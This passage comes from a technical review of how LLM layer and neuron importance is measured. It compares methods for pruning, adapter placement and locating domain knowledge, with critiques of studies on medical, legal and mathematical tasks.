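| Qwen3 1.7B after medical training | MMLU (%) | CMMLU (%) | MedQA (%) | MMCU-Medical (%) | CMB (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
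| Copies of the least necessary layers | 61.6 | 64.3 | 49.2 | 66.2 | 64.4 | 61.1 |
| Layers inserted at regular intervals | 59.8 | 65.5 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 63.5 | 61.2 |
| Complete ADEPT method | 62.8 | 66.9 | 50.8 | 71.0 | 65.4 | 63.4 |

Choosing layers by necessity made no difference to the average in this model, so the gain depended on combining it with the adjusted learning rates. In Llama 3 8B, the same choice raised scores by about 3.5 points on both Chinese-language medical tests. Zhang and colleagues also report that a version that adds no layers performs much worse, but its five scores for Qwen3 1.7B are identical to those of the ordinary LoRA baseline, which suggests a copying error.

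ADEPT's scores measure how dispensable each layer is for general text. They don't identify medical layers, so the same ranking could guide adding legal or financial knowledge. The added layers also make the model larger and slower, whereas TrimLLM is meant to make it smaller and faster.

### Other scores and what they cost

Abbes and colleagues compared several other scores with both necessity and plasticity. The correlations below are averages for transformers:

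| Score | What it measures | Cost | Correlation with necessity | Correlation with plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | How steeply the loss changes with the layer's weights | A few forward and backward passes | +0.47 | −0.66 |
| Residual norm (resnorm) | A projected-residual signal intended to guide adapter placement | No training | +0.46 | −0.89 |
| Activation norm | Size of the layer's activations | One ordinary run per example | −0.35 | +0.84 |
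| Shapley-style score (ShapLoRA) | Average contribution over different combinations of components | Very high if exact, so usually approximated | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| TALE | Accuracy after removing the layer | One run per layer and example, repeated after each removal | −0.32 | +0.65 |
| Learned mask | Whether training keeps a layer's on–off switch on | At least one training run | – | – |

Depth probably accounts for much of this pattern. Activation norm usually grows toward the top of a transformer, where plasticity is also high, while the residual-norm score is largest in the earliest layers. Comparing each score with the layer number would show how much information the score adds beyond depth.

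Shapley scores account for layers that can replace each other. In the earlier example, removing either of two layers that hold the same fact raises the loss by 0.05, and removing both raises it by 1.00. A layer's Shapley value is the average effect of removing it, taken over all the orders in which the layers could be removed. Removing either layer raises the loss by 0.05 if it is removed first and by 0.95 if it is removed second, so each layer scores 0.50. Computing exact values for 32 layers would require testing 2³² (about 4.3 billion) combinations.

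A learned mask is a set of switches, one per layer, trained with the weights or after them. Like a Shapley score, it can reflect which other layers are present. The result depends on the training data and on how strongly the objective rewards switching layers off.

TALE scores layers by removing them from a copy of the model that hasn't been fine-tuned, so it should correlate with necessity, but in the table it correlates with plasticity. Abbes and colleagues suggest that scores which use information from fine-tuning tend to correlate with plasticity, but TALE uses none. The direction of its ranking is a more likely explanation. Naim and colleagues first remove the layer whose absence leaves accuracy highest, so a high TALE score marks a layer the model can do without. Abbes and colleagues don't state which way they ranked TALE's layers. If they treated a high score as high importance, reversing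 the ranking would give correlations of +0.32 with necessity and −0.65 with plasticity, close to those of the gradient norm.

Gradient scores take the training data into account with the least computation. *Aletheia* (Saket, 2026) adds up each layer's gradient norm over five batches and puts adapters in the half of the layers with the highest totals. Across ten models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, this reduced training time by an average of 23 percent. But adapting any half of the layers would save some time, and Saket doesn't compare the layers selected by gradient with a random half.

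Qwen2.5 3B also learned the training task less well when only the selected layers had adapters. Its loss on held-out data was 0.368, even with 25 percent more training steps, compared with 0.311 when every layer had an adapter. Saket reports that the method lowers the main models' MMLU scores by at most half a point, but the tests used only 200 MMLU questions, too few to establish such a small difference.

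### Choosing a score for each purpose

Removal scores are a better guide to pruning than low plasticity, because in many transformers the layers that change least are among the most necessary. The scores should be measured again during training, because a ranking made before fine-tuning can become outdated, most likely near the top of the model, where training tends to make its largest changes. Removing late layers is probably safer before or early in training, so that the remaining layers can learn the task.

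For adapter placement, the best default is to train adapters in every layer if the hardware allows it. Otherwise, removal and gradient scores are reasonable ways to choose layers, but the developer should compare the chosen layers with random layers, and with the first or last layers, on held-out questions. Plasticity is less practical here because measuring it requires training adapters in every layer first.

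Choosing late layers may be worthwhile to save training time, even if early ones score higher. Gradients only travel back to the lowest trainable layer, and the software can store and reuse the output of the frozen layers below it. Zuo and colleagues found that choosing eight layers from the upper half of Qwen2.5 0.5B made training 1.46 times as fast as ordinary LoRA, compared with 1.13 times when they chose from all layers. Perplexity was only 0.6 to 1.8 percent higher than when they chose from all layers.

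To avoid forgetting, a developer who needs only one field at a time can train a separate LoRA adapter for each and switch between them, leaving the original weights unchanged. If one model has to learn several fields in turn, plasticity can help find layers where the updates may interfere with each other. General abilities need a separate test, and a removal scan on general text can show which layers to protect. ADEPT's results suggest that adding capacity in other layers can work, if the developer can afford to run the larger model.

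## Testing whether important layers are specific to a domain

A layer that matters for medical questions may matter just as much for legal ones. Showing that layers are specialized by domain requires comparing layer rankings from several tasks, then checking whether differences in the rankings affect the finished model. TrimLLM's results on other fields can't show this specialization, because Hu and colleagues changed both the training data and the removed layers from one model to the next.

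### Comparing rankings

The first part of the test needs two domains with several tasks in each:

1. Choose tasks that all use the same answer format, such as four sets of multiple-choice medical questions and four sets of legal ones.
2. Draw at least three separate calibration samples from each task.
3. Rank the layers of one model on every sample, using the same score each time.
4. Take the k highest-ranked layers from each sample and compute the Jaccard overlap for every pair of samples. Average it separately for samples of the same task, for different tasks in one domain, and for tasks in different domains.

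The three averages point to different conclusions:

| Same task, new sample | Same domain, different task | Different domain | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | Layers are specialized by domain |
| High | Low | Low | Layers are specialized by task, or by something like answer format |
| High | High | High | The same layers matter everywhere |
| Low | Low | Low | The ranking is mostly noise |

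Two tasks per domain are too few. Two medical and two legal tasks can be divided into pairs in only three ways, so the best-matching pairs would line up with the domains by chance one time in three. Eight tasks can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways, which lowers the chance to about 3 percent. Testing a 32-layer model on eight tasks, with three samples of 500 questions per task, requires about 396,000 answers.

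An overlap also has to be compared with chance. Two random selections of k layers from a model with n layers share k²/n layers on average, which gives an overlap of roughly

J = k / (2n − k)

The overlap expected by chance is 0.14 when each ranking selects 8 of 32 layers and 0.33 when each selects 16. An overlap of 0.33 is therefore well above chance in the first case but no better than chance in the second.

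### Swapping the layers

Two rankings can differ without either being better for a given task. The second part of the test checks this by training on domain A three times, using the layers chosen for A, the layers chosen for B, and a random selection of the same size. Each run must use the same amount of training. The tester then repeats all three runs on domain B.

Both directions are necessary because one ranking may simply be better for every purpose, perhaps because it came from more data. The benefit of matching the layers to the domain is

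advantage = ½ · [(A with A's layers − A with B's layers) + (B with B's layers − B with A's layers)]

where each term is the accuracy on that domain. If A's layers are three points better on both domains, the two differences are +3 and −3, and the advantage is zero. The random selection shows whether choosing layers helps at all.

### Overlap between four instruction datasets

Zuo and colleagues compared layer rankings across datasets in Qwen2.5 0.5B, which has 24 layers. They trained it separately on Chinese and English versions of Alpaca (general instructions), on Code-Alpaca (programming instructions) and on Dolly, which they class as dialogue. For each trained model, they scored each layer by how much the prediction changed when they disabled its attention and MLP outputs, and took the top seven. The average overlap between the top-seven sets for different datasets was 0.395, and they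 concluded that the important layers are highly task-dependent.

The formula above gives an overlap of about 0.17 for random selections. But layers 0, 1 and 2 were in the top seven for all four datasets. Suppose every selection includes these three layers and draws its other four at random from the remaining 21. Two selections would then share 3 + 16/21, or about 3.8, layers on average, for an overlap of about 0.37. The reported average is barely higher, so outside these three layers the selections agree about as much as random ones would.

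The Chinese and English versions of Alpaca share six of their seven layers, an overlap of 0.75, which is much higher than the average. If only the core layers were shared and the rest were random, a given pair would overlap this much about 1 percent of the time. Similar instructions therefore seem to rely on similar layers, even in different languages.

Three of the other five pairs share only the core, an overlap of 0.27. The reported average implies that the remaining two pairs share four layers each. However, the layer lists that Zuo and colleagues give for Dolly and Code-Alpaca share at least five layers, so one of these results probably contains a small error.

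Low overlap between unlike datasets could mean that they depend on different layers, or that everything below the core is noise. Repeated samples help distinguish the two. For the same model size and number of layers, five calibration draws gave an average overlap of 0.65, or about 5.5 shared layers out of seven, while the five unlike pairs averaged 0.32. Sampling noise alone is unlikely to produce such a large gap. However, the repeated draws used the score from Adaptive-LoRA, which disables parts of the untrained model, and scores from the trained and untrained models agree on only five of the top seven layers.

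A comparison in Qwen2.5 3B avoids this problem by using the Adaptive-LoRA score throughout. Layers selected on different datasets overlapped by 0.45 to 0.51, compared with 0.65 for repeated draws. If both experiments selected the same number of layers, the selected layers differ between datasets by more than sampling noise, but by much less than the comparison in the smaller model suggests.

Even this difference in the selected layers may come from how Code-Alpaca's answers start rather than from their subject matter. The score measures changes in the probability of the next token, which for an instruction is the first token of the response, and a program usually begins differently from an explanation.

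Zuo and colleagues also ran part of the swap test on the 3B model. They trained adapters on English Alpaca in three sets of layers:

| Layers with adapters | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Chosen on English Alpaca | 75.2 |
| Chosen on Code-Alpaca | 73.5 |
| Random | 70.2 |

Using the ranking from the wrong dataset gained 3.3 points over random layers, and using the ranking from the right one added another 1.7. So about two-thirds of the benefit came from choosing layers that are useful for both datasets. They also trained on Code-Alpaca and Dolly with adapters in the layers chosen for Alpaca, which gave 72.8 and 73.1 percent, but they don't report results with the layers chosen for those datasets, so we can't compute the advantage in both directions. The experiment shows where to put adapters, but not which layers can be removed from the model.

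### One task's layers tested on another

Hinostroza and colleagues ran a larger swap test, without fine-tuning. They made eight shortened versions of LLaMA-3-8B, each missing a quarter of the model. For each version, they used the training questions of one task to choose what to remove, and then tested it on all eight tasks:

| Test | Parts chosen on the same task (%) | Parts chosen on the other seven tasks, average (%) | Best of those seven (%) |
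|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 49.6 | 44.6 | 51.4, ARC-Easy |
| ARC-Easy | 75.0 | 67.4 | 74.5, ARC-Challenge |
| BoolQ | 84.1 | 68.5 | 78.1, WinoGrande |
| HellaSwag | 71.5 | 69.0 | 73.6, ARC-Easy |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 41.0 | 44.2, HellaSwag and PIQA |
| PIQA | 79.1 | 75.0 | 78.5, ARC-Easy |
| WinoGrande | 73.8 | 68.4 | 71.8, BoolQ |
| MMLU | 63.0 | 40.5 | 50.5, OpenBookQA |

On all eight tests, calibrating on the same task beat the average of the alternatives. The mean difference was 8.2 points, but BoolQ and MMLU account for more than half of the total difference. On three tests, calibrating on another task's questions gave a slightly better result than calibrating on the test's own.

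To see whether subject matter explains the pattern, we can use these results to compute the advantage defined above for ARC-Easy paired with each of the other tasks:

| Task paired with ARC-Easy | What it tests | Advantage of matching (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | School science | −0.6 |
| PIQA | Everyday physics | 2.7 |
| WinoGrande | Which noun a pronoun refers to | 4.2 |
| OpenBookQA | School science | 4.4 |
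| HellaSwag | Likeliest continuation of a text | 5.2 |
| BoolQ | Yes-no questions about a passage | 12.6 |
| MMLU | Academic subjects | 15.3 |

The two ARC tests come from the same collection of science questions and differ in difficulty. Swapping the layers selected for each makes essentially no difference, as one would expect if layers were specialized by domain. But OpenBookQA also covers elementary science, and the layers selected for it suit ARC-Easy no better than those selected for a pronoun-resolution task.

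The two largest values come from tests with a different format from the others. BoolQ is the only one with yes-or-no answers, and MMLU is the only one that Hinostroza and colleagues ran with five worked examples in the prompt. They suggest that the yes-or-no format may make BoolQ unusually sensitive to pruning, and that MMLU needs calibration questions that cover its broad range of knowledge. Running MMLU without worked examples would show how much of its advantage comes from the prompt.

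Fine-tuning would probably shrink all of these differences, since it made even random removal competitive at this size of cut.

### Large differences between mathematics and code

Individual layers can show much larger differences between datasets. Removing layer 14 of OLMo reduced accuracy by about 41 percent on MathInstruct but by only about 1 percent on Code-Alpaca. In Mistral, removing layer 23 raised accuracy on MathInstruct but lowered it by about 6 percent on Code-Alpaca.

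A difference of 40 percent is too large to be sampling noise. In LLaMA-3-8B, Hinostroza and colleagues found that the sets of relevant and irrelevant layers stayed the same with about 500 or more examples. But they measured accuracy on these two datasets by whether the model predicted the last token of each example. The last token of a worked mathematics problem is often part of the answer, while a program may end with a closing bracket that follows from the syntax. Layer 14 might therefore matter for working out answers of any kind, and seem irrelevant to code only because the last token of a program is easier to predict.

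Accuracy-based scores vary more between datasets than cosine scores do. Hinostroza and colleagues take this as evidence that a layer's relevance depends on the task, but a noisier score would also vary more. Comparing the variation between datasets with the variation between repeated samples of one dataset would separate the two explanations.

Layers 8 and 16 of OLMo were critical across the datasets, so a developer trimming the model for any of these datasets would have to keep both layers.

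### The same questions scored in different ways

The clearest evidence that format affects a ranking comes from *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, by Song and colleagues. They removed layers one at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and scored the models on MMLU in three ways. One method compared the probabilities of the answer options, another compared the probabilities of text that continues the question, and the third had the model write an answer.

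With both probability-based methods, accuracy fell mainly when an early layer was removed. When the model had to write its answer, removing middle or deep layers also caused large drops. The subject matter was the same in all three cases, so the difference must come from how the model answered.

This affects how to interpret Song and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning relies on deeper layers than knowledge and retrieval do. Their evidence includes these single-layer removals:

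| Test | Ability | Scoring | Largest losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Common sense | Probabilities | Up to 30 points, in early layers |
| Key-value retrieval | Finding a stored item | Probabilities | Up to 80 points, in the first few layers |
| MathQA | Mathematics | Probabilities | Up to 6 points, in early layers, with smaller losses into the middle |
| GSM8K | Mathematics | Written solutions | 60 points or more, in early and middle layers |

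All of these results are for Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3 8B, GSM8K scores also fell sharply without certain deeper layers, such as layers 23 and 35.

The two mathematics tests, MathQA and GSM8K, give very different results, though accuracy on MathQA may have had less room to fall. Song and colleagues scored retrieval by probabilities and GSM8K by written solutions, so we can't tell from their results how much of the difference in depth comes from reasoning and how much from writing. The comparison would be fairer if the model also wrote its answers on the retrieval test.

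A layer's importance also depends on what the prompt contains. Song and colleagues tested Llama on OpenBookQA with and without supporting evidence in the prompt. With the evidence, accuracy was higher and removing a layer lowered it less, especially for middle and deeper layers. A layer that seems important for science questions may therefore matter less when the prompt supplies the relevant facts.

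### Legal tasks and the location of their neurons

Each MLP sublayer contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the residual stream, then adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number back to the stream. Researchers can measure and disable neurons individually, so they can test specialization more finely than by removing whole layers.

Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, did this for seven models and seven tasks. Three of the tasks covered Chinese, US and Swiss law. The others covered medicine, mathematics, everyday physics and translation. They counted the components of attention as neurons too, and scored each neuron by

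score = h · ∂P/∂h

where h is its activation and P is the probability of the correct answer. The product estimates how much P would fall if h were set to zero. For each task, they selected the 0.5 percent of neurons with the highest average score.

Within each model, the most influential neurons were distributed across the layers in a broadly similar way for all seven tasks, but the distribution differed between models. In Gemma 3 12B, these neurons were mostly in the middle MLP sublayers. In Llama 3.1 8B, they were concentrated in the query and key parts of attention, from the first layer to about two-thirds of the way up. If law and medicine relied on different layers, their most influential neurons should be at different depths, so the similarity across tasks is evidence against layer-wise specialization. However, a layer with many influential neurons isn't necessarily the most harmful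 one to remove.

Shi and others, cited by Abbes and colleagues, found a similar result for alignment training, which teaches models to follow instructions and behave acceptably. They used learned masks to find the layers that matter for this training, and these layers overlapped heavily between datasets. But the datasets all served a similar purpose, so the result may not apply to law and medicine.

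The tasks differed more in which neurons were selected than in how deep those neurons were. In Llama 3.1 8B, 37 percent of the selected neurons were the same for all seven tasks, compared with 6 percent in Qwen3 8B and none in GPT-OSS 20B. Onami and colleagues then excluded these shared neurons and found that disabling the remaining neurons selected for a task mainly hurt performance on that task.

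That shows specialization by task more than by domain. Any neurons for law in general should affect all three legal tests, but Onami and colleagues saw only a weak tendency of this kind, in three of the models. The legal tests shared relatively many neurons with one another, but in four models they also overlapped substantially with medicine and everyday physics. The legal tests also differ in language and jurisdiction, which could hide what they have in common.

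Some of these neurons also seem to help the model produce a valid answer. Disabling the selected neurons lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy on everyday physics from 78.8 percent to zero, although guessing would give 50 percent. On Swiss law, disabling the same number of random neurons raised its accuracy from 14.2 to 43.6 percent. Disabling random neurons can't have taught the model any law, so it must have changed how the model answered.

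### Specialized neurons in the same layers

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used a design that controls for format more carefully. They tested six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Every problem came with a nearly identical alternative that had a different answer, such as 132 − 129 and 130 − 129. They scored each MLP neuron by

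score = (z − z′) · ∂D/∂z

Here z and z′ are the neuron's activations on the original and alternative problems, and D measures how much more strongly the model predicts the original answer than the alternative one. A neuron that responds only to the prompt's layout has nearly the same activation on both problems, so its score is close to zero.

For each task, they took the 0.1 percent of neurons with the highest scores, which was roughly 1,300 to 2,500 neurons depending on the model. They then ran the model on a different task and gave those neurons the activations they would have had on the alternative version of each problem. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points:

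| Domain used to find the neurons | Loss on other tasks in that domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | Less than 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All pairs of tasks | 25.9 | 2.5 |

The losses were about ten times as large within a domain as across domains, and the pattern was consistent across the six models. The tasks' top neurons had an average overlap of 0.129 within a domain and 0.030 across domains. Two random selections of this size would overlap by about 0.0005, so even tasks in different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance. At an overlap of 0.129, two tasks in the same domain share less than a quarter of their top neurons.

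Han and colleagues used 46 tasks, which avoided the usual problems of having only two or three per domain and also let them test whether grouping the tasks by domain was better than grouping them at random. The difference in overlap was highly significant. A clustering method that wasn't given the domains recovered nearly the same four groups.

Yet the neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle-to-late layers. Only the language neurons were also common in early layers. This would explain why specialization is clear in neurons but hard to find in whole layers. If a layer has 20,000 neurons, of which 30 are crucial for law and a different 30 for medicine, removing the layer disables both groups. The layer then ranks as important for both fields, even though they share no crucial neurons.

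If medicine and law follow this pattern, a developer who wants to remove only what a field doesn't need should remove neurons or channels instead of layers. That would fit the earlier finding that pruning neurons for a chosen domain left general abilities mostly intact.

Han and colleagues' domains, however, are broad kinds of thinking, not fields of knowledge. A medical question and a legal question can both require reading a passage and applying a rule, so they may have more in common than arithmetic and social reasoning do. Repeating the experiment with several medical and several legal tasks would directly test whether important layers are specific to a field.

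Format may also explain some of the overlap within domains. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same prompt template, with two solved examples before the question. Han and colleagues took the other two tasks from existing benchmarks, so one could check whether the seven share more neurons with one another than with those two. Arithmetic problems written in words and in symbols relied on many of the same neurons, which is some evidence that the overlap doesn't come only from format.

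Shared vocabulary is another possible explanation, because physical tasks mention objects and social tasks mention people. To test this, Han and colleagues used GPT-2, which represents the meanings of such words but can't solve the reasoning problems. Its neurons separated language from reasoning but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning. This suggests that vocabulary alone doesn't produce those divisions, although GPT-2 is also much smaller than the other models.

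### Separating the domain from format, difficulty and length

A medical dataset and a legal dataset usually differ in more than their subject. To control for answer format, a tester can use each set of questions twice, once with options to choose from and once with written answers. This gives four rankings:

| | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Ranking 1 | Ranking 2 |
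| Law | Ranking 3 | Ranking 4 |

The two rankings in each row should agree most closely if the domain matters most, and the two in each column should if the format matters most. This test also needs repeated samples, to show how closely two rankings from the same domain and format can agree.

A test's difficulty can change every layer's importance score. Suppose removing a layer reduces the correct option's lead over its closest competitor by 0.10 on every question. If 20 percent of the model's correct answers on the legal test had a smaller lead than that, but only 3 percent on the medical test, the layer will look almost seven times as important for law. Comparing the layers' rankings instead of their scores removes much of this effect. The tester can also choose questions so that the full model is about equally accurate in both fields. Han and colleagues' domains were nearly matched in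 this way, with average accuracies between 81 and 85 percent.

Length is harder to control because legal questions often include long passages. A model may need more attention sublayers to connect facts that are far apart, in any domain. Onami and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found the most influential neurons in the middle MLP sublayers because those studies used short, simple inputs. Onami and colleagues didn't vary length while keeping the task the same, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

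To check whether question length affects the ranking of layers, a tester can add irrelevant text to short medical questions until they are as long as the legal ones, then rank the layers again. The new ranking may move toward the legal one even though the questions are still medical. Only the remaining difference between the two rankings could then reflect the domain.

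## Whether a layer ranking survives further training and carries over to other models

Removal tests can take hours, so developers would like to reuse a ranking. They might score a model once and keep the ranking throughout fine-tuning, which works if pretraining, the initial training on general text, determines which layers matter. They might also apply one model's ranking to another, which works if the same functions occur at similar depths in both models.

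### Mathematics before and after further training

In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal and colleagues removed one layer at a time from four versions each of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The versions were the base model, one tuned to follow instructions, one trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning (distillation), and one trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The researchers tested each version on 1,000 problems from GSM8K and the 500 in MATH500.

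The same layers stood out in all four versions: layer 23 in Qwen, and layers 15 and 18 in Llama. Removing one of them lowered accuracy by 60 to 80 percent, and the pattern was the same for easy and hard problems. Without layer 1 in Qwen, or either of the first two layers in Llama, the models could not write coherent text.

On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the largest drops were only 10 to 30 percent, presumably not counting the earliest layers. This profile didn't change with further training either. Nepal and colleagues conclude that mathematical reasoning, unlike factual recall, requires specialized layers, which form during pretraining.

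The two kinds of question may differ for a simpler reason: a written solution has many steps and a factual answer has one. Suppose removing a layer lowers the chance of getting any one step right from 99 to 80 percent. In relative terms, accuracy then falls by 19 percent on one-step questions and by 72 percent on six-step problems, where it drops from 94 to 26 percent. If this were the whole explanation, the same layers should also cause the largest drops on TriviaQA, but no layer stood out there.

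The sample answers suggest that the critical layers matter especially for arithmetic. One problem asks how long it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages per 20 minutes. Qwen without layer 23 correctly found a speed of 0.4 pages per minute, then divided 120 by 0.4 and got 2,400 instead of 300. Llama without layer 15 also set up the problem correctly, but divided 20 by 8 and got 4 instead of 2.5. This fits Shrestha and colleagues' finding that removing layers near the middle of Llama causes errors even in sums with single-digit answers.

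Nepal and colleagues also looked for signs of the critical layers in the activations. They grouped the tokens of a long prompt by the similarity of their vectors, and compared the groups at each layer with those after the first layer. On mathematics, the groups changed most in layers 20 to 25 of Qwen and 13 to 18 of Llama, which include all three critical layers. On TriviaQA, the groups hardly changed. But they used only one prompt for each kind of task, and the trivia prompt contained less varied tokens, so they treat this result as exploratory.

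### Medical models before and after fine-tuning

None of those models had trained on a field like medicine. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with UltraMedical, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on medical text. They tested both models on two tasks based on patient records: choosing the correct definition of a medical term from five options, and judging whether a term is jargon that a layperson wouldn't understand.

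To find which parts of a model produce the answer, they used the fact that the final vector in the residual stream is a sum. The score the model gives to an answer letter is therefore a sum too:

score(letter) = Σ U(letter) · Cⱼ

Here Cⱼ is what component j adds to the final vector, after rescaling, and U(letter) is the vector that the output matrix uses for that letter. A component is either an MLP sublayer or an attention head. Each of this model's 32 layers has one MLP sublayer and 32 heads, the parallel units that make up its attention sublayer, so there are 1,056 components. Keng and Sun measured how often each component, taken alone, favoured the correct letter.

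Attention heads in layers 17, 26 and 31 and the MLP in layer 29 were the top four components in both models on the definition test. The agreement between the two models' full rankings was 0.72 on definitions and 0.59 on spotting jargon, on a scale that has a maximum of 1 and gives more weight to the top places. When Keng and Sun disabled each model's top 20 components for definitions, both models fell to chance level. Disabling the other model's highest-ranked components did about the same damage.

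Medical fine-tuning didn't move the components that matter for this test, but it didn't improve the model's results either. UltraMedical scored 74.1 percent on definitions and 53.1 percent on spotting jargon, while the general model scored 76.1 and 58.8 percent. The comparison therefore can't show where a model would store medical knowledge gained from fine-tuning. LLaMA-7B, by contrast, gained 32 points on MedMCQA.

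Fine-tuning changed how strongly some components push toward an answer. In the jargon test, UltraMedical gave 368 wrong answers where the general model was right, and 367 of them labelled an ordinary term as jargon. Keng and Sun then trained a weight for each component and left everything else fixed. The best weights for UltraMedical almost switched off a head in layer 30 and the MLP in layer 29, and raised its accuracy from 53.1 to 56.1 percent. But that MLP is also one of the four best components for definitions, so removing it could help on one medical test and hurt on another. A stable set of components therefore doesn't guarantee a stable ranking for the whole field.

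Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, studied eight models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5 families, three of them medical. They ran each model on 100 million tokens of medical articles and compared which MLP neurons were active. Within each family, the patterns were similar before and after fine-tuning. The small differences were mostly in the final layers in Llama, rose and fell across the layers in Qwen, and peaked early in Phi.

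Their measure, edit distance, may understate the changes. It counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into another. The patterns 10101010 and 01010101 differ at all eight neurons, but their edit distance is only two, because deleting the first 1 and adding a 1 at the end turns the first pattern into the second. Since each neuron has a fixed place and its own weights, counting the positions that differ would be more informative.

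Small changes can also have large effects. When Tanwar and colleagues removed the weight changes from fine-tuning, average accuracy on ten medical tests fell from 72.4 to 25.3 percent in Llama, but only from 80.2 to 74.4 percent in Qwen and from 79.3 to 78.9 percent in Phi. Much of Llama's drop may come from failing to answer in the right format, but the comparison still shows that models with similar activation patterns can behave very differently.

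### Whether to score once or after each epoch

Critical layers probably stay critical during further training, so one scan beforehand can identify layers to protect. This is also consistent with Abbes and colleagues' finding that, in most small and medium-sized transformers, fine-tuning changes the most necessary layers least.

A developer removing layers chooses from the bottom of the ranking, where the scores are close together. Suppose removing each of three layers on its own lowers accuracy by 60, 3 and 2 points respectively, and an epoch of training shifts each of these figures by up to two points. The first layer remains the most important, but the other two can easily change places. Stability at the top of a ranking is therefore of little help in deciding which layer to remove next.

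These studies also left every layer in place during training. In TrimLLM, each removal changes the input to the later layers, and training then adapts the model to the missing layer. Hinostroza and colleagues found that removing layers can make a moderately important layer highly important, even without training. The channels ATP chose during fine-tuning often differed from those it chose beforehand.

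A reasonable compromise is to scan once, protect the few layers whose removal does the most damage, and rescore only the rest after each removal. Removing eight of 32 layers takes 228 removal tests with a full scan each time. Protecting eight layers cuts this by about a quarter, to 172, with 32 tests in the first scan and 140 in the seven later ones. The main benefit is that one unlucky calibration sample can't lead the developer to remove a critical layer.

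How long rescoring takes depends on the test. One full scan with written mathematics took Nepal and colleagues 4 to 11 hours on an A100, so 228 tests would take about 28 to 78 hours. A developer could use short answers or the loss for most rounds and check written answers every few rounds. If the model scores no better than chance before training, the first scan has to use the loss.

To test directly whether a ranking survives, one could score all the layers on several samples of medical questions before and after fine-tuning. If the rankings before and after training agree as closely as rankings of the same model on different samples, training has made no measurable difference. The agreement of 0.72 between the rankings for the general model and UltraMedical lacks this baseline.

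### Where different methods find medical knowledge

If a model's important layers are stable, different methods might be expected to agree on where they are. In medicine they don't. Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025), in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, looked for knowledge about ages, symptoms, diseases, drugs and doses in five models. They combined four methods:

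- **Clustering:** they checked whether related items, such as drugs from one medical specialty, have similar vectors at each layer.
- **Saliency:** they measured how steeply the loss changes with each layer's weights.
- **Removal:** they took out one layer at a time, and GPT-4o rated how much the model's answer got worse.
- **Activation patching:** they ran the model on two prompts with different answers, copied one layer's output from the first run into the second, and measured how far this brought back the first answer.

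In Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, most medical knowledge appears to be in the first half. Knowledge of drugs appears in layers 15 to 45, symptoms in layers 0 to 9 and 15 to 40, and diseases in layers 0 to 5 or perhaps 27 to 37. In Qwen 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, most of the methods used to locate medical knowledge point to the second half instead.

These maps depend heavily on the rules used to draw them. For every method except clustering, Marinescu and colleagues marked layers whose smoothed score was in the top quarter for that model. Some layers will always be in the top quarter, even if the scores differ only by noise. For clustering, they marked the layers where the groups became distinct fastest. But in Llama 3.3 70B, the groups were most distinct at layer 63 for symptoms, layer 58 for diseases and layer 78 for drug specialties. A map based on these peaks would have put the clustering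 evidence in the last third of the model.

The removal results are thinner still, because the listed prompts include only one question per topic. The question for drugs asks about the side effects of metformin, and the one for age asks how long people live around the world. The patching scores for doses are also hard to interpret. If L is the lead of one answer over the other, the score is

P = (L_patched − L_second) / (L_first − L_second)

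which is 0 if patching has no effect and 1 if it fully restores the first answer. If the two prompts give leads of 4 and −2, and patching gives 1, the score is 3/6, or 0.5. But if the original leads are 0.3 and 0.1, a patched lead of 1.1 gives a score of 5. Qwen 32B's best average for doses was 7.3, with a standard deviation of 12.3, so small denominators probably account for much of it.

One comparison in this study, between Gemma 3 27B and its medical version, MedGemma 27B, supports the idea that further training leaves the best-scoring layers roughly the same. On six of eight measures, the best layers in the two models were at most two layers apart. For the other two measures, the best layer moved from 34 to 24 for age and from 8 to 0 for doses. However, symptoms and diseases clustered poorly in both models, with the average item closer to another group than to its own.

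In *Beyond Memorization*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) took 100 medical questions that a model had answered wrongly and tried to insert the right answers through model editing, which changes a few weights to correct a single fact. They edited four ranges of layers, which in Llama 3.1 8B were 4–8, 11–15, 18–22 and 25–29. Layers 4–8 worked best, with average scores from 43 to 58 percent depending on the form of the inserted text. The same range was best in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, although in Qwen the deep layers also scored above 40 percent. The researchers did not test layers 0–3.

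Chen, Luo and colleagues conclude that models store medical knowledge mainly in shallow layers. But they selected questions the model had answered wrong, so in most cases it held no correct fact to locate. The experiment therefore shows where new facts are easiest to insert. Part of the score may also be luck, because they shuffled the answer options after editing, and an unedited model might answer some of the same questions correctly with the options in a new order.

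The table lists the depths found for medicine. Relative depth is a layer's number divided by the last layer's number, with layers numbered from 0. The third row comes from Onami and colleagues' study of influential neurons, in which medicine was one of seven tasks.

| Model | Method | Layers | Relative depth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Editing success | 4–8 of 32 | 13–26 |
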